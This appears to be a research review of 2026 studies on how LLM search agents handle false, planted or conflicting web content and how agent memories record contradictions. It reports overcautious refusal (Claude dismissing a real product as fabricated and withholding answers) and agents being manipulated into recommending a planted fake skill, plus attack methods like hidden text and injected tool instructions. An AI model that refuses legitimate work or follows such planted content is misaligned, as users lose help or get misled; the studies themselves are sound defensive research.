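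The researchers lowered one of the three settings at a time to 50% or 0% and kept the other two at 100%, which gave seven conditions including the fully reliable one. They ran 12 systems on 400 questions in each condition, for a total of 33,600 runs. Six were GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and the other six used small open models. Half of the questions came from HotpotQA, which covers facts in Wikipedia. The rest came from BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions are so obscure that models can almost never answer them without searching.

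Three people checked a sample of 50 documents. They identified nearly all the false ones, but 13 of their 69 ratings of supposedly true documents were "not factual". So the fully reliable condition probably contains some errors.

### Five outcomes and one score

A run can end in five ways. The agent gives the correct answer, confidently gives a wrong one, abstains, uses up its 100 searches without answering, or fails to mark its answer in the required format.

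The reliability-aware score gives credit for abstaining when the evidence is poor. Let ρ be the share of documents in a run that are trustworthy, times the share that are relevant, times the share that are factual. A correct answer scores 1, abstaining or running out of searches scores 1 − ρ, and a wrong or badly formatted answer scores 0.

For example, when half the documents were false, GPT-5-mini at low effort was right in 55.0% of runs, abstained in 26.2% and was wrong in 18.8%. With ρ at about 0.5, its average score is roughly

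0.550 × 1 + 0.262 × 0.5 + 0.188 × 0 = 0.681.

When every document was false, it answered correctly in 29.0% of runs and abstained in 45.0%. Abstentions earn full credit in this condition, so the score rose to 0.74.

Under this rule, an agent gains by answering only if its chance of being right exceeds 1 − ρ. If all the evidence is good, any guess is worth making, as in an ordinary accuracy test. If half of it is bad, the agent should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. If all of it is bad, a guess can never score better than abstaining. This seems sensible, although a real agent doesn't know ρ. The rule is too lenient on agents that never stop, since using up 100 searches gets the same score as promptly admitting ignorance. Rousseau and colleagues acknowledge that another scoring rule could treat the two differently.

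### When every document is false

Here are the results for five systems at 0% factuality.

| System | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Ran out of searches | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 29.0% | 26.0% | 45.0% | 0% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 30.5% | 32.8% | 30.2% | 6.5% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 24.2% | 8.2% | 4.0% | 63.5% | 0.92 |
| SpiqaDR | 4.8% | 79.8% | 15.2% | 0% | 0.20 |
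| Search-R1 | 10.5% | 89.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.11 |

With only false documents to read, the 12 systems still answered an average of 34% of HotpotQA questions correctly, but only 0.3% of BrowseComp-Plus questions. The correct answers must have come mostly from what the models had learned in training. GPT-5-mini at medium effort got 60% of the HotpotQA questions right with the false documents, slightly below the 65.5% it got with no search tool. Search-R1 dropped further, from 32% without searching to at most 21% with the false documents, so it gave up some answers it would otherwise have gotten right.

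These results make the models look slightly better than they are, because some of the false documents are absurd. One describes Debussy as a 17th-century composer who wrote exclusively for the harpsichord. A model trained on basic facts about Debussy can reject this, but a page that gives a museum's closing time as 5 pm instead of 6 pm contains no similar clue that it is wrong.

False documents were also harder to reject than irrelevant ones. DR-Tulu, an open research agent, gave wrong answers in 33.8% of runs when every document was irrelevant and in 59.1% when every document was false.

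### When successive searches disagree

At 50% factuality, an agent that repeats a query can get a true document the first time and a false one the next. Of these tests, this one most closely resembles a source that keeps giving different answers.

Patience should help here. The true documents all rest on the same evidence, while the false ones have no reason to agree with one another. Suppose an agent repeats a query n times and accepts the first answer that two documents share. If no two false documents match, it fails only when it gets fewer than two true documents. Its chance of success is therefore

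1 − (n + 1)/2ⁿ.

That is 50% after three searches, 81% after five and 99% after ten.

To see whether real agents gain anything from this, we can compare them with an agent that believes a single document. At 50% factuality, that agent's accuracy would be midway between its accuracy with all true documents and its accuracy with all false ones. The midpoint also accounts for what the model already knew, since that knowledge contributes to both figures.

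| System | All true | Half true | All false | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, low effort | 72.8% | 54.5% | 23.0% | 47.9% |
| GPT-5-nano, high effort | 79.0% | 67.0% | 22.5% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 81.0% | 68.2% | 30.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 63.2% | 40.8% | 24.2% | 43.7% |
| AutoRefine | 67.4% | 36.0% | 6.5% | 37.0% |

GPT-5-nano scored about 7 points above its midpoint at low effort and 16 above at high effort. It evidently drew on more than one document, and did so better when it searched and reasoned for longer. AutoRefine, a small model that makes few searches, scored almost exactly at its midpoint. Each accuracy has a margin of error of up to five points either way, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

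GPT-5-mini at high effort fell below its midpoint because it often gave no answer. It rarely gave a wrong one (4.8%), but it used up all its searches in 53% of runs, compared with 32% when every document was true.

Rousseau and colleagues also had a model search a sample of the agents' reasoning for complaints about the documents. Search-R1's and AutoRefine's reasoning almost never contained any. Some other agents' reasoning did, but the complaints didn't clearly lead to better answers.

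A website with two versions could be harder for an agent than this test. If a stored copy always gives 5 pm and the live page always gives 6 pm, both answers recur, and the agent can't find the right one by counting how often each appears.

### Planted recommendations

The simulator in *DeepStress* makes errors at random, but someone who manipulates search results has a goal. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents recommend a product or service that someone has planted in their results. Its test, SearchGEO, has 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology.

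Each of 13 models answered every question once with ordinary Google results and six times with manipulated ones, for a total of 308 cases per model. Each manipulation replaced either one or three of the ten results. Some used hidden text, some used false signs of authority, and some used several pages that appeared to support the product independently.

No model recommended a planted product when the search results were clean. When the results were manipulated, models recommended planted products at an average rate of 13.4%, ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude's 0% is based on 264 cases, so a true rate of around 1% is still possible.

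In one manipulation, the search snippet promoted the product but the page was neutral. This is the closest SearchGEO comes to a site that gives different facts by different routes. Models recommended the product in only 1.2% of these cases on average. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they noticed the mismatch, because they could have relied on the page or on the other nine results.

Additional pages had much more influence when they seemed independent. Gemini 3 Flash endorsed the product in 39% of cases when one page supported it and in 77% when three seemingly independent pages did, but repeating the same page made no difference.

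The models that resisted manipulation better seem to have done so in different ways. Claude Sonnet flagged planted results as possibly coordinated and based its answers on the other results. GPT-5.4-mini, which endorsed 0.8% of the products, made only 1.4 searches per case and probably relied on what it already knew. DeepSeek V4 Pro made 4.9 searches per case, more than any other model, and still endorsed 9.1% of the products.

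An answer can also shift towards the planted claim without recommending the product. Chen and colleagues had a model rate this shift by comparing the answer with the one the same agent gave from clean search results. About 6% of the answers that didn't endorse the product had shifted noticeably in its favour.

### Rejecting what is real

An agent could score 0% on SearchGEO by rejecting every unfamiliar product. The researchers therefore ran a smaller test with ten scenarios, in which they asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini to recommend a "skill" (an add-on program) for OpenClaw, a real open-source agent.

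With clean search results, GPT-5.4-mini gave a useful answer in all ten scenarios, while Claude gave none and in eight dismissed OpenClaw or its skills as fabricated or unsafe. When the researchers planted pages about a skill that didn't exist, Claude refused all ten times, and GPT-5.4-mini recommended the fake skill all ten times and supplied the command to install it.

Claude's caution depended partly on the stakes. In four scenarios, the researchers changed the task so that the skill only read information, such as summarising flight prices instead of booking a flight. Claude then stopped dismissing OpenClaw but still withheld a useful answer in three of the four. It didn't dismiss the real product in 11 clean tests with another agent and ordinary developer tools, so the problem may be fairly specific to OpenClaw.

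### One credible document in a long report

Agents that write research reports can accept false claims much more readily. Zhu and colleagues, whose results on the timing of false documents appear in the previous section, tested six combinations of agent software and model on 100 research tasks. For each task, they invented a false conclusion and wrote documents that presented it credibly. A report counted as adopting the conclusion only if it endorsed it, not if it merely mentioned it.

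No report adopted the false conclusion without these documents, but an average of 54.7% did with one. Adding more made little difference to the average, which was 61.0% with three documents and 58.3% with five. The rate for Google's Gemini Deep Research, which received the documents as local files and could still search the web, rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three.

Part of the explanation may be that little on the web contradicts an invented claim. One of the false conclusions concerned a feature that a chemistry program doesn't have. An agent is unlikely to find a page denying a feature that nobody has heard of, so it has to treat the lack of confirmation as a reason for doubt.

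Before the experiment, five models with search tools had classified every document as misleading when asked to fact-check it. Three of those models then powered the agents, so a model could endorse a document in its report that it had earlier rejected. But the researchers had kept only documents that all five models rejected, so we can't tell from this how often such checks work in general.

Zhu and colleagues also measured separately how often models retrieved a false document and how often they then adopted its conclusion. With the WebThinker software, Intern-S1-Pro retrieved a false document in 72% of tasks and adopted its conclusion in 76.4% of those, or 55% of all tasks (0.72 × 0.764). Qwen3.5 retrieved one in 98% of tasks but adopted its conclusion in only 51% of those, or 50% of all tasks. The overall rates are similar, but Intern-S1-Pro often avoided the false conclusion because it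 didn't retrieve the document, whereas Qwen3.5 more often retrieved the document and didn't adopt its conclusion.

Having a second agent check each claim in the finished report helped only partly. With the DeerFlow software, this lowered adoption from 60–76% to 20–58%, depending on the model. The second agent searched the same collection as the first, so it could find the false document again and take it as confirmation.

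### False pages that adapt

*The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied false content that adapts to what works. A program wrote a false document for each question, observed how the agent reacted, and revised its methods over three rounds. From the second round, the agents' instructions described the methods the program had used in the previous round.

The researchers count two outcomes as success for the attacker. In the first, the agent adopts the falsehood by using the false document as evidence, even if its final answer is right. In the second, which they call paralysis, the agent notices that the false document contradicts genuine ones and refuses to answer. For example, if the false page gives a museum's closing time as 5 pm, an agent that answers "5 pm" has adopted the falsehood, while one that replies that its sources disagree and it can't tell which is right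 is paralysed.

This table gives averages for five models on three sets of questions. The first two rows are older methods that don't adapt.

| False document | Adopted | Refused because of the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine page with the key fact swapped | 9% | 12% |
| Persuasive page written for the question | 51% | 5% |
| Adaptive method, first round | 27% | 48% |
| Adaptive method, third round | 16% | 49% |

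The adaptive method affected the most answers, but mainly by causing refusals. Adoption fell between the first and third rounds, perhaps because the agents by then had descriptions of earlier methods. The false documents had also changed, so the table doesn't show how much each change contributed.

The agents refused partly because of their instructions. Wang and colleagues told them to refuse if the documents clearly contradicted one another, not to judge which document was more credible, and not to use prior knowledge.

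An agent that declines to answer because its documents contradict one another has evidently noticed the contradiction, which is fairly encouraging. But the test can't show how well the agents would have resolved it if they had been free to try.

Qwen3-Max could answer 74% of the HotpotQA questions without any documents. But in the first adaptive round, it refused 59% of them because of a conflict, and only 20% of its answers were both correct and free of the false document's influence.

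### What each response costs

Adopting whatever a page claims is cheap for the company running the agent. In *DeepStress*, AutoRefine used about the same amount of computation whether its documents were good or bad. But when the claim is false, the user gets a wrong answer, usually with no sign of a problem.

Abstaining avoids that, but the agent can end up withholding answers it could have given. GPT-5-mini at low effort abstained in 14% of runs even when every document was reliable. This matters less when the user has another way to find out, such as phoning a museum for its closing time, than when they have an obscure historical question and may have nowhere else to go.

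Searching more takes a lot of resources. When one of the three *DeepStress* settings was at 0%, GPT-5-mini used about 19 times as many resources at high effort as at low effort, on a measure that combines tokens and searches. The extra searches are worthwhile only if they bring in independent evidence. They can help an agent when half the documents are true, but not when all the documents are false or a fetch tool keeps returning the same stored copy.

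An agent can consult its parametric knowledge, meaning what the model learned in training, without another search, and this protects it well against absurd claims about famous people. Parametric knowledge is least useful for facts that change, which are often the reason for searching in the first place. An agent that always trusted it over the web would reject a museum's new opening hours as well as false ones.

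### Why the rates can't be ranked

The studies' headline figures aren't directly comparable because they count different things. SearchGEO reports at most 31%, Zhu and colleagues report 55% for one document, and Wang and colleagues report 75% for adoption and refusal combined in their first round.

| What the agent does | *DeepStress* | SearchGEO | Zhu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
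| Endorses the false claim | No credit | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Refuses because sources conflict | Partial or full credit if some evidence was bad | Not a failure | Not a failure | Failure |
| Gives the right answer but cites the false page as evidence | Full credit | Not a failure | Not a failure | Failure |

The false claims also face different competition. A planted product in SearchGEO has to displace well-known brands, while an invented research finding may have no rival. That could be why extra supporting pages mattered a lot in SearchGEO and very little to most of Zhu and colleagues' agents. *DRNoise* counts only tasks that the agent had solved without the false page, so its rates have a different denominator. The studies also tested different models, and none included the strongest ones of late 2026.

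Comparing models within a single study is safer because they all face the same cases. Even then, their ranking may not hold for another task. GPT-5.4-mini was the second most resistant of the 13 models to planted products, but it accepted 17 of the 18 fake skills that the researchers planted for three agent systems.

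## What makes a model believe one source over another?

Suppose one page lists a museum's closing time as 5 pm and another lists it as 6 pm. Both times are plausible, and nothing in either text shows which is right. If a model still picks one, something other than the claim itself must influence the choice, such as the name of the source, the number of times the claim appears, or its place in the prompt. Several experiments hold the claims fixed and vary one of these factors at a time.

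### The name of the source

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) varied the source's name. They made 7,440 pairs of profiles of invented people, buildings, companies and so on, and the profiles in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. Models couldn't know the right answer from training, and writing style couldn't favour either profile because both were plain tables.

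The researchers asked 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, to choose between the two values. They asked first without sources, then with an invented source for each table: a government agency, a newspaper, a private person or a social media user. They measured a model's preference for a source by how much the probability of the answer it supported changed. If a model gives answer A a 50% chance without sources, and 65% when an agency supports A and a social media user supports B, its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. The researchers showed each pair in both orders so that they wouldn't mistake a habit of choosing the first table for a preference for its source.

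All 13 models preferred a claim with a named source to one marked "No source available". The overall ranking put government first, then newspapers, then people and social media users. The models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. This is a sensible default, but the invented agencies had no record of accuracy, so the models must have relied on how official the names sounded, which a ticket seller can imitate.

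Neither value was more likely to be right, so the best response was to abstain. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability of about 12% or less, even with sources named. Asking a model which source it finds more credible does not reliably predict its choices. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model's stated preference was the opposite of the one it showed when resolving conflicts.

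A source's name can also outweigh differences in quality. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as agents that search for items for a user, such as hotels. The agents chose the item from a preferred source about two thirds of the time even when it met one fewer requirement than the item from a dispreferred source. When the better item came from the preferred source, they almost never chose the worse one. Hiding the sources weakened the preference.

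Song and colleagues' prompt, which countered the models' preconceptions about sources, reduced the effect, and so did supplying missing information about the items. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), which studied real news outlets, academic venues and shops, found that telling models to disregard their preferences mostly didn't work. Song and colleagues' prompt may have worked better because it addressed a specific cause, the models' tendency to fill gaps in the information with assumptions about the source.

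### Repeating a claim

Schuster and colleagues then set a government agency against social media users and gave the users' claim extra support in three ways.

| Support for the social media claim | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table naming two users | 6.2 points |

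When the social media claim appeared in two tables, all 13 models switched to it, even if both tables came from the same user. When it appeared in one table that named two users, they stayed with the government's claim. The models evidently responded to repetition and hardly at all to the number of users making the claim. A careful reader would do the reverse, since a copy adds no independent evidence. Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

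*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) found a similar result with real web pages. Naphade gave four models up to ten documents that opposed their initial answer to a yes-or-no question. All four changed their answers more often when the documents were rewordings of a single document than when they were distinct. A Gemini 2.5 model changed its answer on 75.6% of questions with the reworded documents and 63.7% with the distinct ones.

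Repetition had less influence when the model started with one document on each side. In that setup, distinct documents influenced Llama 3.1 70B more than rewordings did, but this didn't hold consistently for smaller models. In SearchGEO's test of planted products, repeating the same page had no effect on Gemini 3 Flash, possibly because the model is newer or because recommending a product is a different task.

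Naphade also asked Llama 3.1 70B which document mattered most to its answer, then removed the documents one at a time to see which one actually did. The model named the right document on only 26% of questions. An agent's explanation of why it believed one page over another may therefore be wrong.

Agreement can even overturn an answer that a model knows well. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. Accuracy dropped less on facts when the model also knew related facts. As the number of opposing voices grew, it fell from 90% to 80% on these facts and from 76% to 60% on more isolated ones, which would include a museum's closing time.

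### Training a model to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues tried to correct the repetition effect by training one small model, Gemma 3 4B. Let T be the original model's answer probabilities without repetition, and let S and S′ be the trained model's probabilities without and with it. Training minimises

0.2 × KL(T ‖ S) + 0.8 × KL(T ‖ S′),

where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the model's existing source preferences. The second penalises it for changing its answer because a table appears twice.

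The researchers trained the model on newspapers and people, then tested it on government agencies and social media users, with a prompt to consider credibility. When a government agency was compared with an unnamed source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept 72.5% of its preference for the agency, which fell from 29.6 points to 21.5.

In comparisons between government agencies and social media users, training cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 and raised the preference for government from 3.4 points to 9.1. Before training, one extra copy had shifted this model's answer about ten times as much as whether the source was a government agency or a social media user. The training works well when the model must choose between two tables, but the researchers haven't shown that it works on ordinary web pages or with models that reason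 before answering.

### A user's word against a sensor

*Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (Zhang, Qin and Chen, 2026) studies conflicts between a user's statement and sensor readings. In one example, a smartwatch's readings indicate that the user is walking, but the user says they are sitting at a desk. The study tested four open models, with 4 to 35 billion parameters, on 252 such cases. Each case had four possible answers, and the sensors were always right. The table gives the range across the models.

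| Sensor data | Cases | Chose the sensors' answer | Chose the user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw motion readings | 144 | 0–1.6% | 90–100% |
| Event log from a smart home | 48 | 8–38% | 63–92% |
| Labelled health measurements | 60 | 5–55% | 0–15% |

The models followed the user most when the sensor data was hardest to read. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the format of the data rather than a tendency to please the user. They note that one of the four models had no training to follow instructions or satisfy users, yet it still sided with the user in at least 90% of the motion cases.

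"Authority inversion" seems a misleading name, because it suggests that the models understood both sources and trusted the wrong one. When the researchers gave two of the models sensor data without any user claim, accuracy was only 28.6% to 40.5%, where guessing would give 25%. A correction that weakens the user's influence in certain layers of the model raised accuracy on the motion cases from almost zero to between 22% and 28%, about the level of guessing. The correction seems to have stopped the models from following the user without enabling them to interpret the sensor data.

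When both claims are ordinary sentences, the preference tends to reverse. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, attributed claims to either a user or a document and tested 27 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The document had more influence in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set. Most models were also poor at telling good claims from bad. On average, a model that knew the right answer kept it only 31% of the time when a document contradicted it, and 41% when a user did.

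Format could matter for websites too. If the museum's page gives its hours as a row of codes and the search snippet gives them in a sentence, a model may follow the snippet simply because it can read the sentence.

### Instructions and facts that arrive through tools

A web page normally reaches an agent as the output of a tool. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Same Payload, Different Channel*, tested whether the channel affects how readily ten open-weight models follow unauthorised instructions. They did not measure whether the models believed facts.

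Models trained for agent work followed instructions in a tool's description in 53.3% of cases, but followed instructions in the tool's output in only 6.7%. For general-purpose models, the figures were 46.0% and 16.7%. Syed and Yasaei used 50 cases for descriptions and a separate 24 for outputs, so differences between the cases may explain part of the gap, although they present the comparison as the same content in two places.

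The comparison between tools and the user's own message is better controlled, because the instruction was identical in both. With the same tools available, the compliance rate of general-purpose models was 35.8 points lower when the instruction came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. For agent-trained models, it was 11.6 points lower.

An agent should ignore commands in a web page, but it still needs to take facts from the page. An agent that rarely obeys such commands may therefore still believe what it reads. Syed and Yasaei conclude that models treat tool output as data, which is how a false closing time would get into an answer.

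In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) tested factual claims directly, but on only one model, Claude Opus 5. He asked the model for the colour code of an invented item and allowed it to abstain. The table shows how often it gave a false code.

| Where the false code appeared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 of 24 | Not tested |
| In an earlier message from the assistant | 0 of 22 | 0 of 24 |
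| In a tool result | 14 of 24 | 7 of 24 |
| In a tool result marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 | Not tested |

A third study undermines the explanation that tool results carry special authority, though the results above look like strong evidence for it. Bronder told the model to inspect two records, then put both in the final message, one as a tool result and the other as plain text. The model gave the false code 57 times out of 60 when it was in the tool result, and 60 times out of 60 when it was in the plain text. The deciding factor may have been whether the task presented the text as a record to consult.

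When the code in the record was correct, the model gave it in 11 of 12 cases without the "unchecked" label but in only 3 of 12 with it, so the label did not make the model more discerning. A verification tool worked much better. In a separate run, the model used it in all 144 conversations and got every answer right.

Each conversation had only one record about the item, so these studies show when the model accepts an unsupported claim but not which of two conflicting claims it prefers.

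### Two versions under the same name

Two versions of the museum's page have the same source name, so a model's choice between them may depend instead on repetition, channel, order and dates. This is an inference, since none of these experiments gave a model two versions of one site.

The closest evidence comes from Schuster and colleagues' test in which neither claim had a source, where repetition had an even stronger effect than when sources were named. An agent could easily create this repetition by accident. If it runs three searches and then opens the museum's page, it may read the old 5 pm snippet three times and the current 6 pm time once.

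The evidence on how order affects models is mixed. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) gave seven small open models a written summary and a series of numbers that supported opposite predictions. The models were generally more accurate when the correct evidence came last. According to *MillStone* (2025), an earlier study, ConflictBank, also found that larger models favour later evidence.

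Other studies found that earlier evidence counts for more. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* measured how much each text contributed to a model's summary. On questions where several things shared a name, the first of about three texts contributed 69% for Llama 3.1 8B. In Naphade's study, Llama 3.1 70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer when the supporting document came before the opposing one. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) found that, on biomedical questions, adding an incorrect document to a correct one reduced models' certainty more when the incorrect document came first.

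The studies disagree, and their tasks and models differ too much to show why. For agents that run several searches, the most relevant result is probably still Zhu and colleagues' finding that false documents did the most damage when they appeared in the last search before the report. That would favour the museum's live page over the snippet, since an agent usually reads the page after the snippet.

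Dates seem to have a more consistent effect. In another of Carletti and colleagues' tests, the two pieces of evidence had timestamps and the newer one was always right. Models followed the timestamps more reliably than they followed signs that a source was incomplete or corrupted. Fang, Tao and Chen (2025) showed in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* that models also respond to meaningless dates. They added artificial publication dates to passages and asked seven models to rank the passages. Some passages moved by as many as 95 places, and in comparisons between two equally relevant passages, the dates reversed up to 25% of preferences on average. If a tool labels an unrevised page with today's fetch date, a model could therefore prefer the page because it looks newer than it is.

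A direct test would give a model two versions of one page and vary their order, dates and number of copies separately. Swapping the order would be especially important because a model that always believes the last text it reads would get every question right if the correct live page always came after the snippet. It would get every question wrong if the order were reversed.

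## What happens to a contradiction in an agent's memory of a site?

In the experiments described so far, an agent could get both versions within one task. An agent that returns to a website another day has only the new page and whatever it kept from earlier visits. If it has already replaced 5 pm with 6 pm in its notes, it can no longer find the contradiction.

When a value changes, an overwriting memory replaces the old value with the new one, while a versioned memory keeps both. Three systems from 2026 show this in practice, although they were built mainly to help agents finish web tasks, not to detect conflicts.

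### WebChallenger's map of a website

*WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026) describes an agent that explores a website before anyone gives it a task. Starting from the homepage, the agent clicks each new button and link and records what happens. If a click leads to a new page, the agent explores that page later, and if a click opens a menu, it stores the menu's items with the button. On a long list it explores only one item, since the others probably work the same way.

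The agent splits every page into sections, such as a navigation bar or a form, and a model writes a one-sentence summary of each section and of the whole page. The resulting site memory is a file with one entry per page. During a task, the agent skims the summaries, picks the sections that look relevant, and reads those in full on the live page.

The agent keeps one entry for each page address, whatever the museum's server returns for that address. The fields that Hwang and colleagues list include neither the time of a visit nor the route. A newsletter link with a tracking tag would get its own entry because the tag changes the address.

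When the agent returns to a page, it counts how many interactive elements (buttons, links, input fields and so on) have appeared or disappeared in each section. It rewrites an ordinary section's summary only if the count is three or more. Changing a closing time from "5 pm" to "6 pm" in the text doesn't add or remove any of these elements, so a summary that mentions the closing time could keep the old one indefinitely. The agent writes the summary of the whole page once and never revises it. The memory has a flag for sections that have changed since their last summary, but the published update procedure doesn't check it.

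An outdated summary does limited harm because it mainly tells the agent where to look. If the agent picks the section with the opening hours, it reads the current text. The prompt for this step also contains a summary of the page, so the model might see 5 pm and 6 pm together and happen to notice the change.

The memory helps the agent find things. On 165 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, the agent succeeded 58.8% of the time with its memory and 51.2% without it. These results don't show how much harm an outdated entry does, because Hwang and colleagues reset the memory before each task and no webmaster updates facts such as opening hours on the simulated sites.

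### Keeping earlier states of a page

*WEB$HELL* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that sits between an agent and its browser. The interface converts each page into files of text, tables, links and available actions, and caches them. Each stored page has its own short address, separate from its web address, so the agent can search or reread the page without fetching it again.

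After the agent clicks a control, the interface captures the resulting page. If the content at the same web address has changed, the interface stores the new state under a new cache address and keeps the old one readable. It also lists the previous state, the agent's action, and the files that differ. If the museum's closing time changed after a click, the agent would see that a text file was different and could compare the two versions.

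If the page returns to an earlier state, the interface reuses that state's cache address. After readings of 5, 6, 5 and 6 pm, the cache would contain two states, and only the log of actions would show their order. Kim and colleagues don't describe recording the capture time or the client identity that the site saw. The cache also lasts for only one task, so it can't help an agent that returns the next day.

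Keeping many pages doesn't have to be expensive. When the researchers added up to 400 irrelevant pages to the cache, the agent's accuracy and costs stayed roughly the same on SealQA, the benchmark with misleading search results. The cost of a rival system that saved pages as ordinary files more than doubled, because it often listed all its files before choosing one.

But irrelevant pages are easier to ignore than two nearly identical versions of the museum's page, which would both match a search for "closing time". A stored version also helps only if the agent reads it. In a test with ten pages fetched per search, the agent inspected about a tenth of its stored pages and never saw 9.5% of the required information in the cache.

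### Notes that an agent can't erase

In *AMBER*, Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to write a note at every step of a task. The system adds each note to the end of a list, and the agent can't change or delete notes afterward. The agent then loses the page, its reasoning and its actions, so the notes are its only memory for the rest of the task. Because the notes stay in order, they would show that the agent read 5 pm before 6 pm, but they would include the route only if the agent wrote it down.

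For comparison, the researchers trained agents that overwrote a single memory at each step. These sometimes lost facts they had recorded correctly. In one task, the agents had to find which reviewers mentioned a product's good fingerprint resistance. Both kinds of agent noted a reviewer called Rachel, then scrolled down and found T. Gannon. The overwriting agent dropped Rachel when it added Gannon, and named only Gannon in its answer.

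With a small Qwen model, the append-only agent succeeded on 36.9% of tasks and the overwriting agent on 32.8%. With a larger model, the scores were 48.8% and 46.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Savadikar and colleagues acknowledge that their examples of lost facts don't show how often facts are lost. They did measure how long error messages lasted in the overwriting memory. The message was still there in 25.6% of runs after two steps and in 0.8% after five.

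Those losses were accidental, but the researchers also trained an overwriting agent on examples that deliberately removed contradictions. The model that wrote the examples had to keep "only the best current version" of each claim. If the memory recorded five reviews for a product but the page showed one, the new memory had to give the count as one and omit the old figure. A second model rejected examples that kept an obsolete claim beside its correction.

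This training raised the small model's success rate to 35.6%, close to the append-only agent's. The examples were also more thorough in other ways, so the rule about contradictions may not explain the improvement. The rule makes sense for finishing a task, but an agent that learns it also learns to erase evidence that a website has contradicted itself.

An agent that can't erase its notes also keeps its mistakes. In one run, the append-only agent repeatedly noted that a post's "Upvote" button was still visible, although the page had already changed it to "Retract upvote". So when two notes disagree, the cause may be the agent's mistake rather than an inconsistency in the website.

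Here is what each system keeps.

| | WebChallenger | WEB$HELL | AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | Summaries, controls and links | Copies of page states | One note per step |
| What identifies a page | Its web address | A cache address for each distinct state | Whatever the note says |
| How long it lasts | Across tasks, but reset in tests | One task | One task |
| Old value | Lost when a summary is rewritten | Kept | Kept if noted |
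| Time | Not listed | Order of actions | Order of steps |
| Route | Not listed | Only the action that led to a change | Only if noted |

### Four visits to the museum

Suppose a fetch tool sometimes returns the live version of the museum's page and sometimes an indexed copy from November, both under the same address. The indexed copy gives 5 pm and the live page gives 6 pm. An agent opens the page on four days in December.

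| Visit | Route | Page gives | Overwriting memory | Memory with provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Index | 5 pm | 5 pm | Index: 5 |
| Tuesday | Live | 6 pm | 6 pm | Index: 5. Live: 6 |
| Wednesday | Index | 5 pm | 5 pm | Index: 5, 5. Live: 6 |
| Thursday | Live | 6 pm | 6 pm | Index: 5, 5. Live: 6, 6 |

The hours appear to change three times, and the overwriting memory keeps no record of the changes. It ends with the right answer only because the last visit happened to reach the live page. If the agent had stopped on Wednesday, the memory would have held 5 pm.

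Adding dates without routes would help a little, because a museum that seems to change its hours every day is odd enough to justify checking again. But an agent that trusts its latest reading would still get the hours wrong on Wednesday, when it read November's text a day after reading the current page.

Some memory designs use two dates to avoid this kind of mistake. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) separates the time when a fact was true from the time when the system stored it. However, the first date is typically when the system observed the fact. For a web page, that would probably be the day of the visit, but the memory should record the date the copy was made.

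The index gave 5 pm both times and the live page gave 6 pm both times, so the value seems to depend on the route rather than the date.

Four visits are fairly weak evidence by themselves, though. Two readings of 5 pm and two of 6 pm can fall in six possible orders, and in two of these each route always gives the same time. If the route made no difference and all the orders were equally likely, the pattern would appear by chance one time in three. With n visits by each route and n readings of each time, the chance is

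2 / C(2n, n),

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n visits out of 2n. For eight visits, this is 2/70, or about 3%.

Regular alternation could also reflect real differences in the museum's hours. Suppose the page gives only the current day's closing time, and the museum closes at 5 pm on Mondays and Wednesdays and at 6 pm on Tuesdays and Thursdays. An agent that always read the live page would then get the same four readings. Fetching the page by both routes on the same day is a better test than waiting for more visits.

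An agent with a complete record of routes still can't rule out that the museum's server deliberately treats crawlers differently, but a date on the indexed copy would make an old page the more likely explanation.

None of the three real systems would reliably record this pattern. WebChallenger's summary could list 5 pm after all four visits, so its lasting memory might keep the first value it read instead of the last. WEB$HELL would keep both states if the visits were part of one task. AMBER's agent might write down all four readings, but it could add the routes only if the fetch tool reported them.

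### The case for overwriting

Facts often change, and an agent then needs the new value. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) gave agents tasks that depended on facts from earlier sessions, such as a customer's address, which the customer sometimes revised. Agents whose memory retrieved old passages by similarity succeeded on 30% to 95% of the tasks with revised facts, depending on the model and type of task. Agents whose memory replaced the old value succeeded on 70% to 100%.

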